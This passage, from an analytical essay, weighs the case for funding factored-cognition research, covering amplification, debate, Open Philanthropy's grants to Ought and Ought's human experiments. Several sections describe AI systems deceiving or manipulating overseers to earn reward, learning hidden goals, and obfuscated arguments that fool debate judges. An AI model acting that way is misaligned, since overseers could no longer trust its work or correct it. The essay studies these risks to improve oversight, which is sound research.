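# Arguments for and against funding factored-cognition research to reduce risks from advanced AI

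## What factored cognition is and the problem it addresses

Factored cognition means splitting a complex thinking task into small, mostly independent pieces, each of which a person or an AI model handles with limited context. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, named the idea and tested it, and its founder Andreas Stuhlmüller set it out in a talk in 2018. That same year, researchers at OpenAI published iterated amplification and debate, two training methods that rely on the same kind of splitting. All of these researchers were looking for methods meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge and train a more capable AI system, which the field now calls scalable oversight. Some funders have paid for research on factored cognition in the hope that it will produce such methods. Whether that was a good use of money depends on several separate claims, some of which researchers have tested.

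### The oversight problem

To train a model, a developer needs some measure of how well the model is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that measure can come from. In Go, a program can count the score using the rules. For labelling photographs or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or rate attempts at it. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale". No single person can do them, or take in enough of the situation to judge how well someone else did them. A developer could in principle wait for the outcome, but that is far too slow to learn from when, for example, a city finds out whether its new transit system was a good idea perhaps ten years later.

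So developers fall back on something they can measure. Reinforcement learning trains a model to do more of whatever earned reward. If the reward is the approval of a judge (the person or model that decides which answer to accept), then training favours answers the judge approves of, and these are correct only to the extent that the judge can tell. Where the judge can't tell, flawed work that looks finished earns as much reward as sound work, and is often easier to produce. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system under strong pressure to raise its user satisfaction ratings, which may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. This can happen even if the model had no prior intention to deceive anyone, because training reinforces deception that earns reward.

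The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are a large example of work that is hard to check. They cover 372 problems and are largely the output of an unreleased model. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without a Lean version might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to have errors, possibly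 serious ones, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the one on a favourite problem.

These look like ordinary mistakes, and the release is no evidence about how OpenAI trained the model. But if a developer had used expert readers' approval of such manuscripts as the reward, the model would have been rewarded for every sign error the readers missed. Mathematics is close to the best case because Lean can check proofs mechanically, while no comparable tool exists for policy memos or security audits. Even in mathematics, the Lean code may not match the written paper. Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, though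 Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

### Splitting a question into a tree

Stuhlmüller's talk for Ought describes the basic unit as a workspace, where one person gets one question and a short time limit, say 15 minutes. They can write notes, reply, or ask subquestions, each of which goes to a different person in a fresh workspace. Each person sees only their own question, the answers to their subquestions, and any documents the question points to. A question like "why did the protagonist crash the car?" makes no sense without the novel, which won't fit in the question, so a person can pass along a reference to the whole book and let others open small parts of it. People are isolated so that nobody builds up unwritten understanding over hours of work. Every step of the reasoning is therefore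 in writing, where a model can learn to imitate it.

People can use factored cognition to produce answers or to judge them. In factored generation, they split up a task to produce an answer. In factored evaluation, they split up the work of judging an answer that someone else, possibly untrustworthy, has already produced. Evaluation may be much easier. For example, a reader can often confirm a line of algebra they would never have thought to write.

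Christiano and colleagues offer an example that suits a small tree: which of two designs for a public transit system is better? The person at the root might ask three subquestions:

- Which design is more useful?
- Which costs less in total?
- What risks or problems does each have?

Whoever receives the question about usefulness can split it again into which needs each design serves, how many people will ride, and how well the system will perform day to day. Performance splits into how often the service breaks down, how average speeds and waiting times compare, and what it costs passengers to get from the station to their door. The person comparing waiting times needs only the two timetables. They pass their answer to the person working on performance, who combines it with two others and passes the result up. This continues until the person at the root has three answers and has to decide.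 Deciding involves value judgments, such as how much extra risk of delay a cheaper system is worth, so the tree has to carry information about values as well as facts.

With three subquestions per node and three levels below the root, this tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes. With *d* levels, it would have (3^(*d*+1) − 1)/2 nodes, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

| Levels below the root | Nodes | Labour at 15 minutes per node |
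|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 364 | 91 hours |
| 10 | 88,573 | about 22,000 hours |
| 20 | about 5.2 billion | about 1.3 billion hours |

Answering a single question with ten levels would take one person roughly eleven years of full-time work. Ten levels is a reasonable number if each person can take only a small step.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised version of such a tree. A person answers a question with the help of identical assistants, each of whom has assistants of their own, and so on. HCH describes what a trained system ought to approximate, though nobody proposes to build HCH itself. Arguments about whether factored cognition could work in principle are usually about how good HCH's answers would be.

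### Avoiding the full tree

Iterated amplification avoids the work of answering every subquestion in the tree by training a model to answer in place of whole branches. In the amplification step, a human answers a question with help from several copies of the model. The human asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and gives a final answer after the copies have replied. In the distillation step, the model learns to produce that final answer directly, without the human or the copies. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the replies. This second model generates most of the training data.

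If distillation worked perfectly, a first model would imitate a person working alone, and a second would imitate a person who consults three copies of the first, equivalent to a tree with one level below the root. After ten rounds, the model would answer as a tree of 88,573 nodes would, although each question in a round would involve no more than one person and three copies of a model. Training would still require many questions, but each would take little work. In reality, distillation loses some accuracy each time. In the 2018 experiments, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

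Those experiments covered five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This result is encouraging for the training loop, but a hand-written program did the splitting in place of H. As Christiano and colleagues say, the experiments therefore give no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

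Debate avoids the full tree differently, by following only one path through it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system answers the same question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows why a single path can be enough. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^40 (about a trillion). No judge can check that directly, so Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong. Alice splits that half again, Bob chooses again, and after forty rounds they are disputing only whether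 one particular number is prime. The judge checks that number and some subtraction. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win, whichever halves he picks.

In theory, the same structure would work for the transit question. One system supports a design with three claims, the other disputes one of them, the first supports the disputed claim with three more, and so on. After ten levels, the judge has seen thirty claims but only has to decide whether one of them is true.

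Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge limited to a manageable ("polynomial") amount of computation can settle problems in the class NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, by looking at one answer and the evidence for it. The same judge watching a perfectly played debate can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which includes perfect play in many board games. They present this only as an analogy, since real systems will not play perfectly and people are not algorithms. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple classifier, saw six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal.

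Amplification in its basic form is factored generation, because the tree produces the answer, though it becomes evaluation if developers use the amplified system to score another model's answers. Debate is factored evaluation, because the debaters supply the answers and the judge checks one disputed part. The two methods also differ in who has to find a good way to split the question. In HCH, a person with 15 minutes must come up with the right subquestions, whereas in debate a system much more able than the judge proposes them and the judge only has to follow. Someone could therefore reasonably be pessimistic about HCH and hopeful about debate.

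### Two senses of "faithful"

The word "faithful" turns up in this literature with two meanings, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A decomposition is *faithful to the whole* if correct answers to the pieces give a correct answer to the original task. Arithmetic guarantees this in the prime-counting example, but the transit tree may well not be faithful. The person forecasting ridership might assume a train every four minutes, while the person estimating costs, in a separate workspace, prices a train every ten. Each would have answered their own question correctly, but the person at the root would be comparing the benefits of one system with the costs of another, and couldn't tell this from the three answers they received.

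*Faithful reasoning* is stated reasoning that reflects what actually led a model to its answer. A model can give a sound decomposition but have reached its answer in some other way, and faithful reasoning can still be bad.

The distinction matters for amplification in particular. In his talk, Stuhlmüller hopes that such a system could produce a bad outcome only through a sequence of reasoning steps that humans endorse. But distillation copies only the tree's answers. Christiano and colleagues say that the trained model may solve the task "in a totally different way from the decomposition used by the human", and they count this as an advantage because treating a problem as a whole is often much more efficient. Stuhlmüller acknowledges this in later notes on the talk, and suggests inspecting the trained network's internals to verify that it behaves as the tree would. So even a decomposition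 that is faithful to the whole doesn't show how the distilled model reaches its answers.

### The five premises behind the case for funding

In the same notes, Stuhlmüller writes that factored cognition is a research question and not by itself an approach to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Arguing that a grant for this research would reduce risk requires at least five premises.

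1. *People will need to judge work they cannot check directly.* The mathematics manuscripts make this easier to believe than it was in 2018. It could still fail to matter much, if automatic checks like Lean spread to most of the work that is dangerous to get wrong, or if some other method of oversight turns out to be good enough.

2. *The work, or its evaluation, divides into pieces that someone can handle with little context.* Christiano and colleagues ask for surprisingly little here. The copies need not collaborate efficiently. If ten of them together do 10% better than one, the training signal still points upwards, and human organisations manage at least that in many fields. Stuhlmüller sounds less sure. He points to a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader solves with concepts built up over weeks of easier exercises, and says it isn't clear to him how a crowd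 of people with 15 minutes each would replace that. His framework can run any computer program in principle, so if it fails, it will be because people could not put the right program together out of short tasks. The "or" in this premise is important too. Perhaps nobody can write a proof in 15-minute pieces, and yet many people could check one that way.

3. *Sound pieces guarantee a sound whole, even when a participant tries to deceive.* The first half of this is faithfulness to the whole, and it is demanding even when everyone is honest. If each of the 40 nodes in the small tree is right 99% of the time, independently, and any error spoils the result, then the root is right only about 67% of the time. (Real trees can include cross-checks, which help.) The second half is what debate depends on. Irving and colleagues state it as their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute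 a lie", and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. The best-known threat to it is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which no participant can locate the flawed step.

4. *Developers will accept the cost.* In the toy experiments amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. That seems bearable, but on realistic tasks the human demonstrations would cost far more than a hand-written program does. Debate has one advantage here: the full argument has to run only during training, and afterwards the system can simply state its answer. Irving and colleagues want safe methods to be competitive with unsafe ones, and a company in a race will presumably hold them to that.

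5. *Extra money brings results in time that would not otherwise come.* This one is about the grant, and the first four can all be true while it is false. Both of the 2018 papers came out of OpenAI, a laboratory with its own reasons to pursue the work. Governments have since begun to pay as well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for instance, grew out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute and had funding from Australia's industry department. A philanthropist has to ask which experiments such institutions would have left undone, and whether the answers would arrive before developers have settled on some other way of supervising their systems.

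## The grants to Ought, 2018 to 2020

Ought's largest funder in its early years was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between May 2018 and January 2020, Open Philanthropy made three grants to Ought totaling $3.1 million. All three were for general support, so Ought could decide how to spend the money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller fund that supports work on risks to humanity's future, added $60,000.

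| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | A case in four parts |
| November 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $10,000 | Interesting approach, strong team |
| March 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | The same, and to make Ought less dependent on two donors |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years | Relevance to AI alignment |
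| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | "Basic pros and cons" as before; a committee set the amount |

The last amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists only $1,333,333, although Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform BitMEX, was almost certainly meant to provide the other $260,000. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, announced that Delo would supply around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate. In its donor acknowledgments the following February, Ought (2020) credited exactly $260,000 of Open Philanthropy's money to that partnership. Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after Delo faced legal charges. He never paid, and Moskovitz and Tuna covered the grants he was supposed to share. Good Ventures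 seems never to have updated its figure.

### The case in 2018

The first grant went to an organisation with almost no history. Ought had spent $82,477 in the year to February 2018, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*. Daniel Dewey investigated the grant, and the reasons appear in Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*:

- Open Philanthropy considered research on deliberation and amplification an important approach to AI safety, and a neglected one.
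- Paul Christiano, a co-author of the papers on amplification and debate that came out that year, was excited by Ought's plan, and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement.
- The plan looked flexible, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and adjust.
- There were some minor signs of competence. Ought had an affiliation with Noah Goodman at Stanford and a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator, and Stuhlmüller had already done some research, built and tested prototypes, and given talks.

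"Important" is a claim that people will need better ways to judge AI systems' work, and "neglected" suggests that extra money would make a difference. The list includes no reason to think that hard tasks divide into small pieces, or that a tree of honest and dishonest participants would reach the right answer. That omission is defensible for a first grant to a group whose job was to find out, but it means that most of the technical optimism came from Christiano. Even the statement that amplification is relevant to alignment cites one of his essays in a footnote, so the first two reasons are less separate than they look.

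Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers from Ought and would have treated any as a bonus, so peer review would provide little check on the work. Instead, Dewey and another technical adviser planned to phone Stuhlmüller once a year and review whatever Ought had published. They would ask whether Ought had hired anyone, how research, implementation and testing had each progressed, whether other researchers had noticed or built on its work, and whether any significant plans had changed.

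Open Philanthropy also said it might renew the grant if Ought wanted more staff while keeping reasonable reserves, or if Ought needed to extend its funding after two to two and a half years with a team of four. In either case, Dewey expected to lean strongly towards giving more, as long as Ought's research progress looked impressive "to us and our technical advisors". Other measures of success mattered less to him at that stage.

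This is a sensible condition for exploratory work, but it leaves a lot to the funder's judgment. Open Philanthropy didn't say what finding would make it stop funding the work. A careful experiment showing that people can't split up hard questions would have been useful to the field, but it's unclear whether it would have counted as impressive progress.

### What outsiders could check afterwards

Open Philanthropy renewed its support after eighteen months with a grant of $1,000,000. It explained the grant in a couple of sentences, writing that Ought worked on "factored condition" (a slip for "cognition"), that this work was relevant to alignment, and that the grant followed the one from 2018. Two months later, it justified a larger grant by saying that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups.

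The only arguments in the past write-ups favor the grants. The 2018 write-up has no section on reservations, and the 2019 write-up makes no case for or against. Readers can check the dates, the amounts, and the four original reasons, but they can't find out what the reservations were, how Ought did on the follow-up questions, or which results had impressed the advisers. Dewey may well have done all the follow-up he planned, and done it well, but outsiders couldn't learn from it.

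A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the size of the January 2020 grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material that the organisations had submitted, met to discuss it, and then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes, which presumably explains why the grant was $1,593,333 rather than a round number. It didn't name the members, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone with ties to Ought voted.

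Open Philanthropy said it set up the committee because it had found it hard to understand each grantee well enough to provide proper oversight, and because it thought other donors sometimes believed its investigations went deeper than they did. Donors might have made this mistake with Ought by counting its three grants as three endorsements, when the published reasoning for the second and third adds very little to the reasoning for the first.

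Short explanations were normal for this funder. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas and found that 23 had a main text of one paragraph. Someone who had seen some of the internal analyses replied that they were pretty good, but that publishing them would invite critics to treat every error as a scandal. Others answered that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes its calculations, corrects them in public and is more trusted for it. Publishing one paragraph of reservations about Ought would have had far smaller downsides than publishing a full analysis, and readers would have known what "pros and cons" referred to.

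### Whether Ought was short of money

The tax filings allow a better test of the claim that hiring limited Ought more than funding did. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), the fund's managers liked Ought's approach and team but gave only $10,000 because they understood hiring to be the bigger constraint. They also wanted the grant to show future applicants what kind of organisation the fund would support. The managers repeated this reasoning in the fund's *April 2019* (2019), when they gave $50,000.

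| Year to end of February | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Months of spending in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $809,500 | $546,024 | $292,751 | 6 |
| 2020 | $4,745,714 | $1,183,867 | $3,835,849 | 39 |
| 2021 | $1,778,546 | $1,174,218 | $4,425,979 | 45 |
| 2022 | $796,178 | $1,559,266 | $3,767,971 | 29 |
| 2023 | $5,063,386 | $3,124,620 | $5,706,738 | 22 |

Ought needed the money in the first of these years. Without the $525,000, it would have ended the year about $232,000 short, assuming it received the whole amount in that year. Hiring was also slow. The copy of the tax return on Siviq shows three employees and $194,201 spent on contractors. Recruitment then picked up. ProPublica lists five people paid more than $100,000 in the year to February 2020, compared with only Stuhlmüller the year before.

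Starting in 2020, Ought's spending stayed flat for a year while its reserves grew. Its lowest year-end balance from then through February 2023 was $3.77 million, more than the $2.59 million total of the two later grants. So if every other donor had given the same amounts, Ought could have paid for everything it did up to early 2023 without those two grants.

That assumption may be false, since other donors may have given partly because Open Philanthropy did. Ought might also have spent less if its reserves had been smaller. Reserves help with hiring too, because few people leave a good job for an organisation that could close in six months, and a two-year grant is supposed to leave some money in the bank. Still, the 2018 grant probably paid for work that would otherwise have shrunk or stopped, whereas the later two, about five times as large, mainly provided financial security. The case that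 the later grants made a difference has to rest on that security, or on what Ought did with its reserves years later.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano published a technical argument for Ought in 2019, though Open Philanthropy published none of its own. By then Ought was mainly running experiments on factored evaluation with human participants. Christiano illustrated the underlying question with an employer who wants to reward experts for good work on hard problems but can't tell good work from bad. He asked whether the employer could divide the judging into smaller pieces, give those to other experts, and reward good work on the pieces in the same way.

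Christiano thought this mattered for AI because, in the best case, a trained model behaves like an expert paid according to the score used in training. Developers therefore need a score that rewards experts for revealing what they know, not just for looking right. Finding one is an incentive problem that researchers can study with human experts today. He thought people working on alignment should use this analogy as much as they could.

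The second step is about timing. Factored evaluation was a major part of his best guess at how to align powerful systems, and he thought developers might one day replace the people in Ought's experiments with trained models. He wanted the experiments to work well at scale before any model was powerful enough to take part. Along the way, he expected to learn enough to substantially revise the scheme or reject it, while mistakes would still do little harm.

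Christiano also gave reasons that don't depend on his view of alignment being right. Work is easier to delegate when feedback is immediate. For example, it is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps people work out how to get what they want. He was more confident that this problem was real than that the current understanding of alignment was correct. Without progress on it, he expected AI to improve faster at designing technologies and manipulating people than at helping humanity with long-term challenges. He thought society would benefit from knowing how to delegate hard, open-ended problems even if AI weren't a concern, though he said it wouldn't be his top priority in that case.

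He called Ought probably the best current opportunity to turn extra money into more AI safety. He put its spending at around $1 million a year, which fits the filings. He also guessed that an hour's work by a very competent contractor who shared Ought's aims did as much good as a donation of $25 to $50, on top of the $25 wage. At that rate, ten hours a week for three months would be worth a donation of roughly $3,250 to $6,500. Ought soon had more applicants than it could manage and took the advertisement down for a while, so it had enough willing participants even if it lacked engineers and managers.

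The argument about timing is the strongest part of this case because it holds even if factored evaluation fails. If an experiment had led Christiano to abandon the scheme in 2020, it would have saved effort later. But the argument applies only until models can play the experts, because experiments with people then no longer give earlier results.

The analogy with experts is weaker. Christiano set aside the possibility that a model learns some goal of its own during training, in which case rewarding the right thing may not be enough. A contractor playing a dishonest expert for $25 an hour is also a much easier opponent than a system trained hard towards whatever fools the judge. Success with people would therefore be weaker evidence about AI systems than failure would.

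### An adviser with several roles

Christiano advised Open Philanthropy, donated his own money to Ought, and sat on Ought's board. He was already a director in the year ending February 2018, before the first grant. In 2018 Open Philanthropy described him as its technical adviser and a fellow donor to Ought, without mentioning his board seat. In 2019 Christiano introduced himself as a donor and board member, but did not mention advising Open Philanthropy. All three roles were public, but a reader needed two documents to learn of them all.

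The omission in 2018 fits Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, according to which the organization generally stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few older disclosures that were important to understanding the basic case for a grant. By that standard, the board seat probably belonged in the write-up, since trust in Christiano was one of the four reasons for the grant.

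There is no sign that Christiano stood to gain financially. The filings show no pay from Ought in any year, and about an hour and a half of work a week in the year to February 2019. Stuhlmüller alone could elect and remove directors. Christiano also gave $900,000 of the $3.8 million in funding that Ought announced in 2020, which is good evidence that he believed in the project, though not that he was right. He did have an intellectual stake, because Ought was testing an idea he had helped to invent.

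Christiano's roles also made Ought's funding more fragile than a list of donors would show. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund had worried that almost all of the money came from two sources, which it didn't name. Open Philanthropy and Christiano supplied 92% of the round announced in 2020. Because Christiano also advised Open Philanthropy, Ought could have lost both funders if he had changed his mind.

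Was it reasonable to defer to him anyway? Very few people in 2018 had thought hard about amplification, and a programme officer who ignored the person who knew most about it would have been throwing away information. How much an endorsement is worth depends on how likely the adviser would be to withhold it from a bad project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project in five of this kind deserves funding:

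- An adviser who endorses 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones raises the chance from 20% to 50%.
- A second adviser, equally discerning and judging separately, raises it to 80%. If the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 50%.
- An adviser who is fond of the whole approach, and endorses 95% of good projects and 70% of bad ones, raises it only to about 25%.

No published evidence shows which kind of adviser Christiano was. His willingness to reject the scheme counts in his favour. But the funder already relied on him to judge whether the topic was important, so it needed someone else to judge the project.

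In the same 2019 round, Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund was more open about deferring to others when he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but he admired how Turner worked, and researchers he trusted were excited about the results. He said that without their endorsement he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large. His explanation lets readers see how deference affected his recommendation and decide whether they disagree.

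Independent assessment also has problems in a small field. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to compare the value of nine grants, including Ought's, after the fact. Most spent two or three hours on it. When the same researcher estimated the value of the same grant with two different methods, the estimates often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion the group mostly agreed, which could reflect shared knowledge or social pressure. In one of the methods, these outside assessors measured the grants against the value of a year of Paul Christiano's work.

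The exercise took about three to five hours per grant, and Sempere recommended slower methods for important decisions. The two later grants to Ought were important enough to justify paying a knowledgeable sceptic for several weeks of work and publishing the sceptic's objections alongside each award.

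## Ought's experiments with human participants

From 2018 to early 2020, Ought tested factored cognition with human participants because language models were not yet good enough at open-ended reasoning. Participants answered exam questions in fragments, wrote programs in ten-minute turns, and judged disputes about texts they could not read in full.

### Dividing the work itself

Ought began with factored generation. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Ought's software, Mosaic, showed each person one workspace at a time, generally for 90 seconds.

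Ought (2018) reports that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write. It thought the same participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. But it also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hard part of factored cognition, which so far seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

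In the same months, Ought tried a looser format called Relay, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020). Each player got ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and code. The player then passed a document of notes and a code editor to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Ought didn't require players to split the problem into a tree, because it wanted to see what strategies they would come up with. The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked on them for 48 hours, and solved four.

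Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but they worked for just 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, so many chains stopped when a slow solo programmer would still have been working. It is hard to blame the division of labour for the failures because, as Ought pointed out, some players could not have solved the problems alone in any amount of time. Goldhaber and Evans think Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, but they had no solo group to compare it with.

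The individual chains are more informative than the total. On one problem, players built quickly on each other's work and had the right answer after three turns. On another, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it failed at least partly because of a bug in a single line of code. The bug remained through to the last player because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it.

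A participant who commented on Goldhaber and Evans's write-up gave examples of work that did and didn't suit short turns. On a problem about prime numbers, someone had noted that the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Writing that test was a good ten-minute job and didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the problem and the code. In a few cases the notes ran to ten pages, and reading them took the whole turn.

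This suggests that adding a well-defined part is easier to divide up than checking whether the parts fit together. But the evidence is only a handful of anecdotes, and Goldhaber himself thought there was little to conclude about factored cognition. The groups found the problems hard, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Why Ought moved to factored evaluation

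In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation. Under the old approach, a participant might list all the nouns in a sentence. Under the new one, they would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a question asking for the nouns. In an update that October, Ought gave four reasons for the change.

The first was that experts, or models trained in the ordinary way, can already produce good answers to many questions. Researchers don't need to rebuild that ability from small steps if people can judge the results. The second was that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

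The third came from the experiments, where the trees of subquestions for tasks of any interesting complexity were extremely large. Ought could shrink them by letting an informed expert answer the easy subquestions directly, so that participants spent their time on the difficult ones. But someone has to identify the difficult ones, and a natural choice for that role is an adversary who wins by finding a place where the decomposition fails. An experiment with such an adversary is already close to factored evaluation.

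The last reason was that factored evaluation compares answers, which gives the developer a reward to train a model on. Factored generation instead produces demonstrations for the model to copy. A model that can't copy them exactly will deviate in some way, and a demonstration doesn't show which deviations are harmless and which are serious.

This change was sensible, and it brought the experiments closer to how developers train models. But even if factored evaluation worked, that would not show whether people can produce answers to hard questions by splitting the work into small pieces, and it would neither strengthen nor weaken the SAT and Relay results.

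### The reading game

Ought needed questions that judges couldn't answer but whose answers the researchers could know. It created them by withholding a text. The texts were album reviews from Pitchfork, an online music magazine, and the game went as follows:

1. A judge gets a question about a review, such as what its author thinks of the album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, which is never the whole review.
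2. Two experts who can read all of it each propose an answer. One expert is honest. The other is malicious and tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible.
3. The judge can ask the experts up to six questions before choosing an answer.
4. Each question starts a new round of the same game. Both experts answer it, and a different judge has to decide which of them is being honest.
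5. A branch ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking anything further.

The experts could lie about almost anything except quotations. If an expert quoted the review, the judge could rely on the quotation's wording and its position in the text.

Suppose the honest expert says that the reviewer admires the album but finds it too long, while the malicious expert says that the reviewer dislikes it. The judge might ask which sentence best shows the reviewer's overall opinion. The experts then offer different sentences, and a second judge has to pick one, perhaps after asking a third judge whether either sentence is sarcastic. If everyone chooses well, the right answer gets back to the first judge, who has read only a few lines of the review.

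By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working on these experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought wanted judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert, but said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

One obstacle was the size of the trees, a problem Ought had hoped to escape by moving away from factored generation. In the most extreme case it reported, a tree ran for over two months without anyone choosing an answer to the original question. By then 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions. If every question has six subquestions, a tree reaches 42 in only two levels (6 + 36), and a third level would add another 216.

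Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. In it, the two experts agree on one path down the tree to explore, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. This makes the game much more like debate.

Strategy was another obstacle. Ought had expected participants to discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win. They did find some, but many depended on the particular rules or on features of music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategy for long stretches, preferably people with a background in probability and logic. Among the candidates so far were:

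- splitting each answer into separate claims and asking for evidence on each
- asking both experts how likely each answer was to be better, and which parts were likely to mislead
- asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then following it
- asking for a complete argument in a standard format at the start, and then checking it piece by piece

Ought thought none of them was sufficient alone. This finding counts against HCH in particular, because if people struggle to find good questions over months of practice with music reviews, there is little reason to assume an arbitrary person with 15 minutes would do it well on a harder subject.

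### The film-review experiment

Ought then tested a simpler set-up and published the results in January 2020. Experts wrote out a whole argument in advance, and each judge evaluated one step without seeing the other steps. In debate as Irving and colleagues describe it, by contrast, the judge usually looks at the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

An expert first read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert was at least 90% sure either way. One example is the claim that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and choosing quotations to support each one. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step of the case.

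Ought made three versions of each of these "claim trees":

- At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the main claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

Every judge gave a probability from 0% to 100%. Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these trees and false in 25. The analysis used 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 for the depth-2 trees, which averaged about four steps each.

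Ought combined the judgments with a "weakest-link" rule, under which one weak step was enough to reject the whole claim. A step counted as weak if a chosen percentile of its judgments fell below a set threshold. For example, if four judges gave a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. With a threshold of 50%, the step would fail, so the claim would be rejected. A lower percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

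Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous in oversight than rejecting a true one. After seeing the data, Ought looked separately at each depth for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision above 80%.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
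|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
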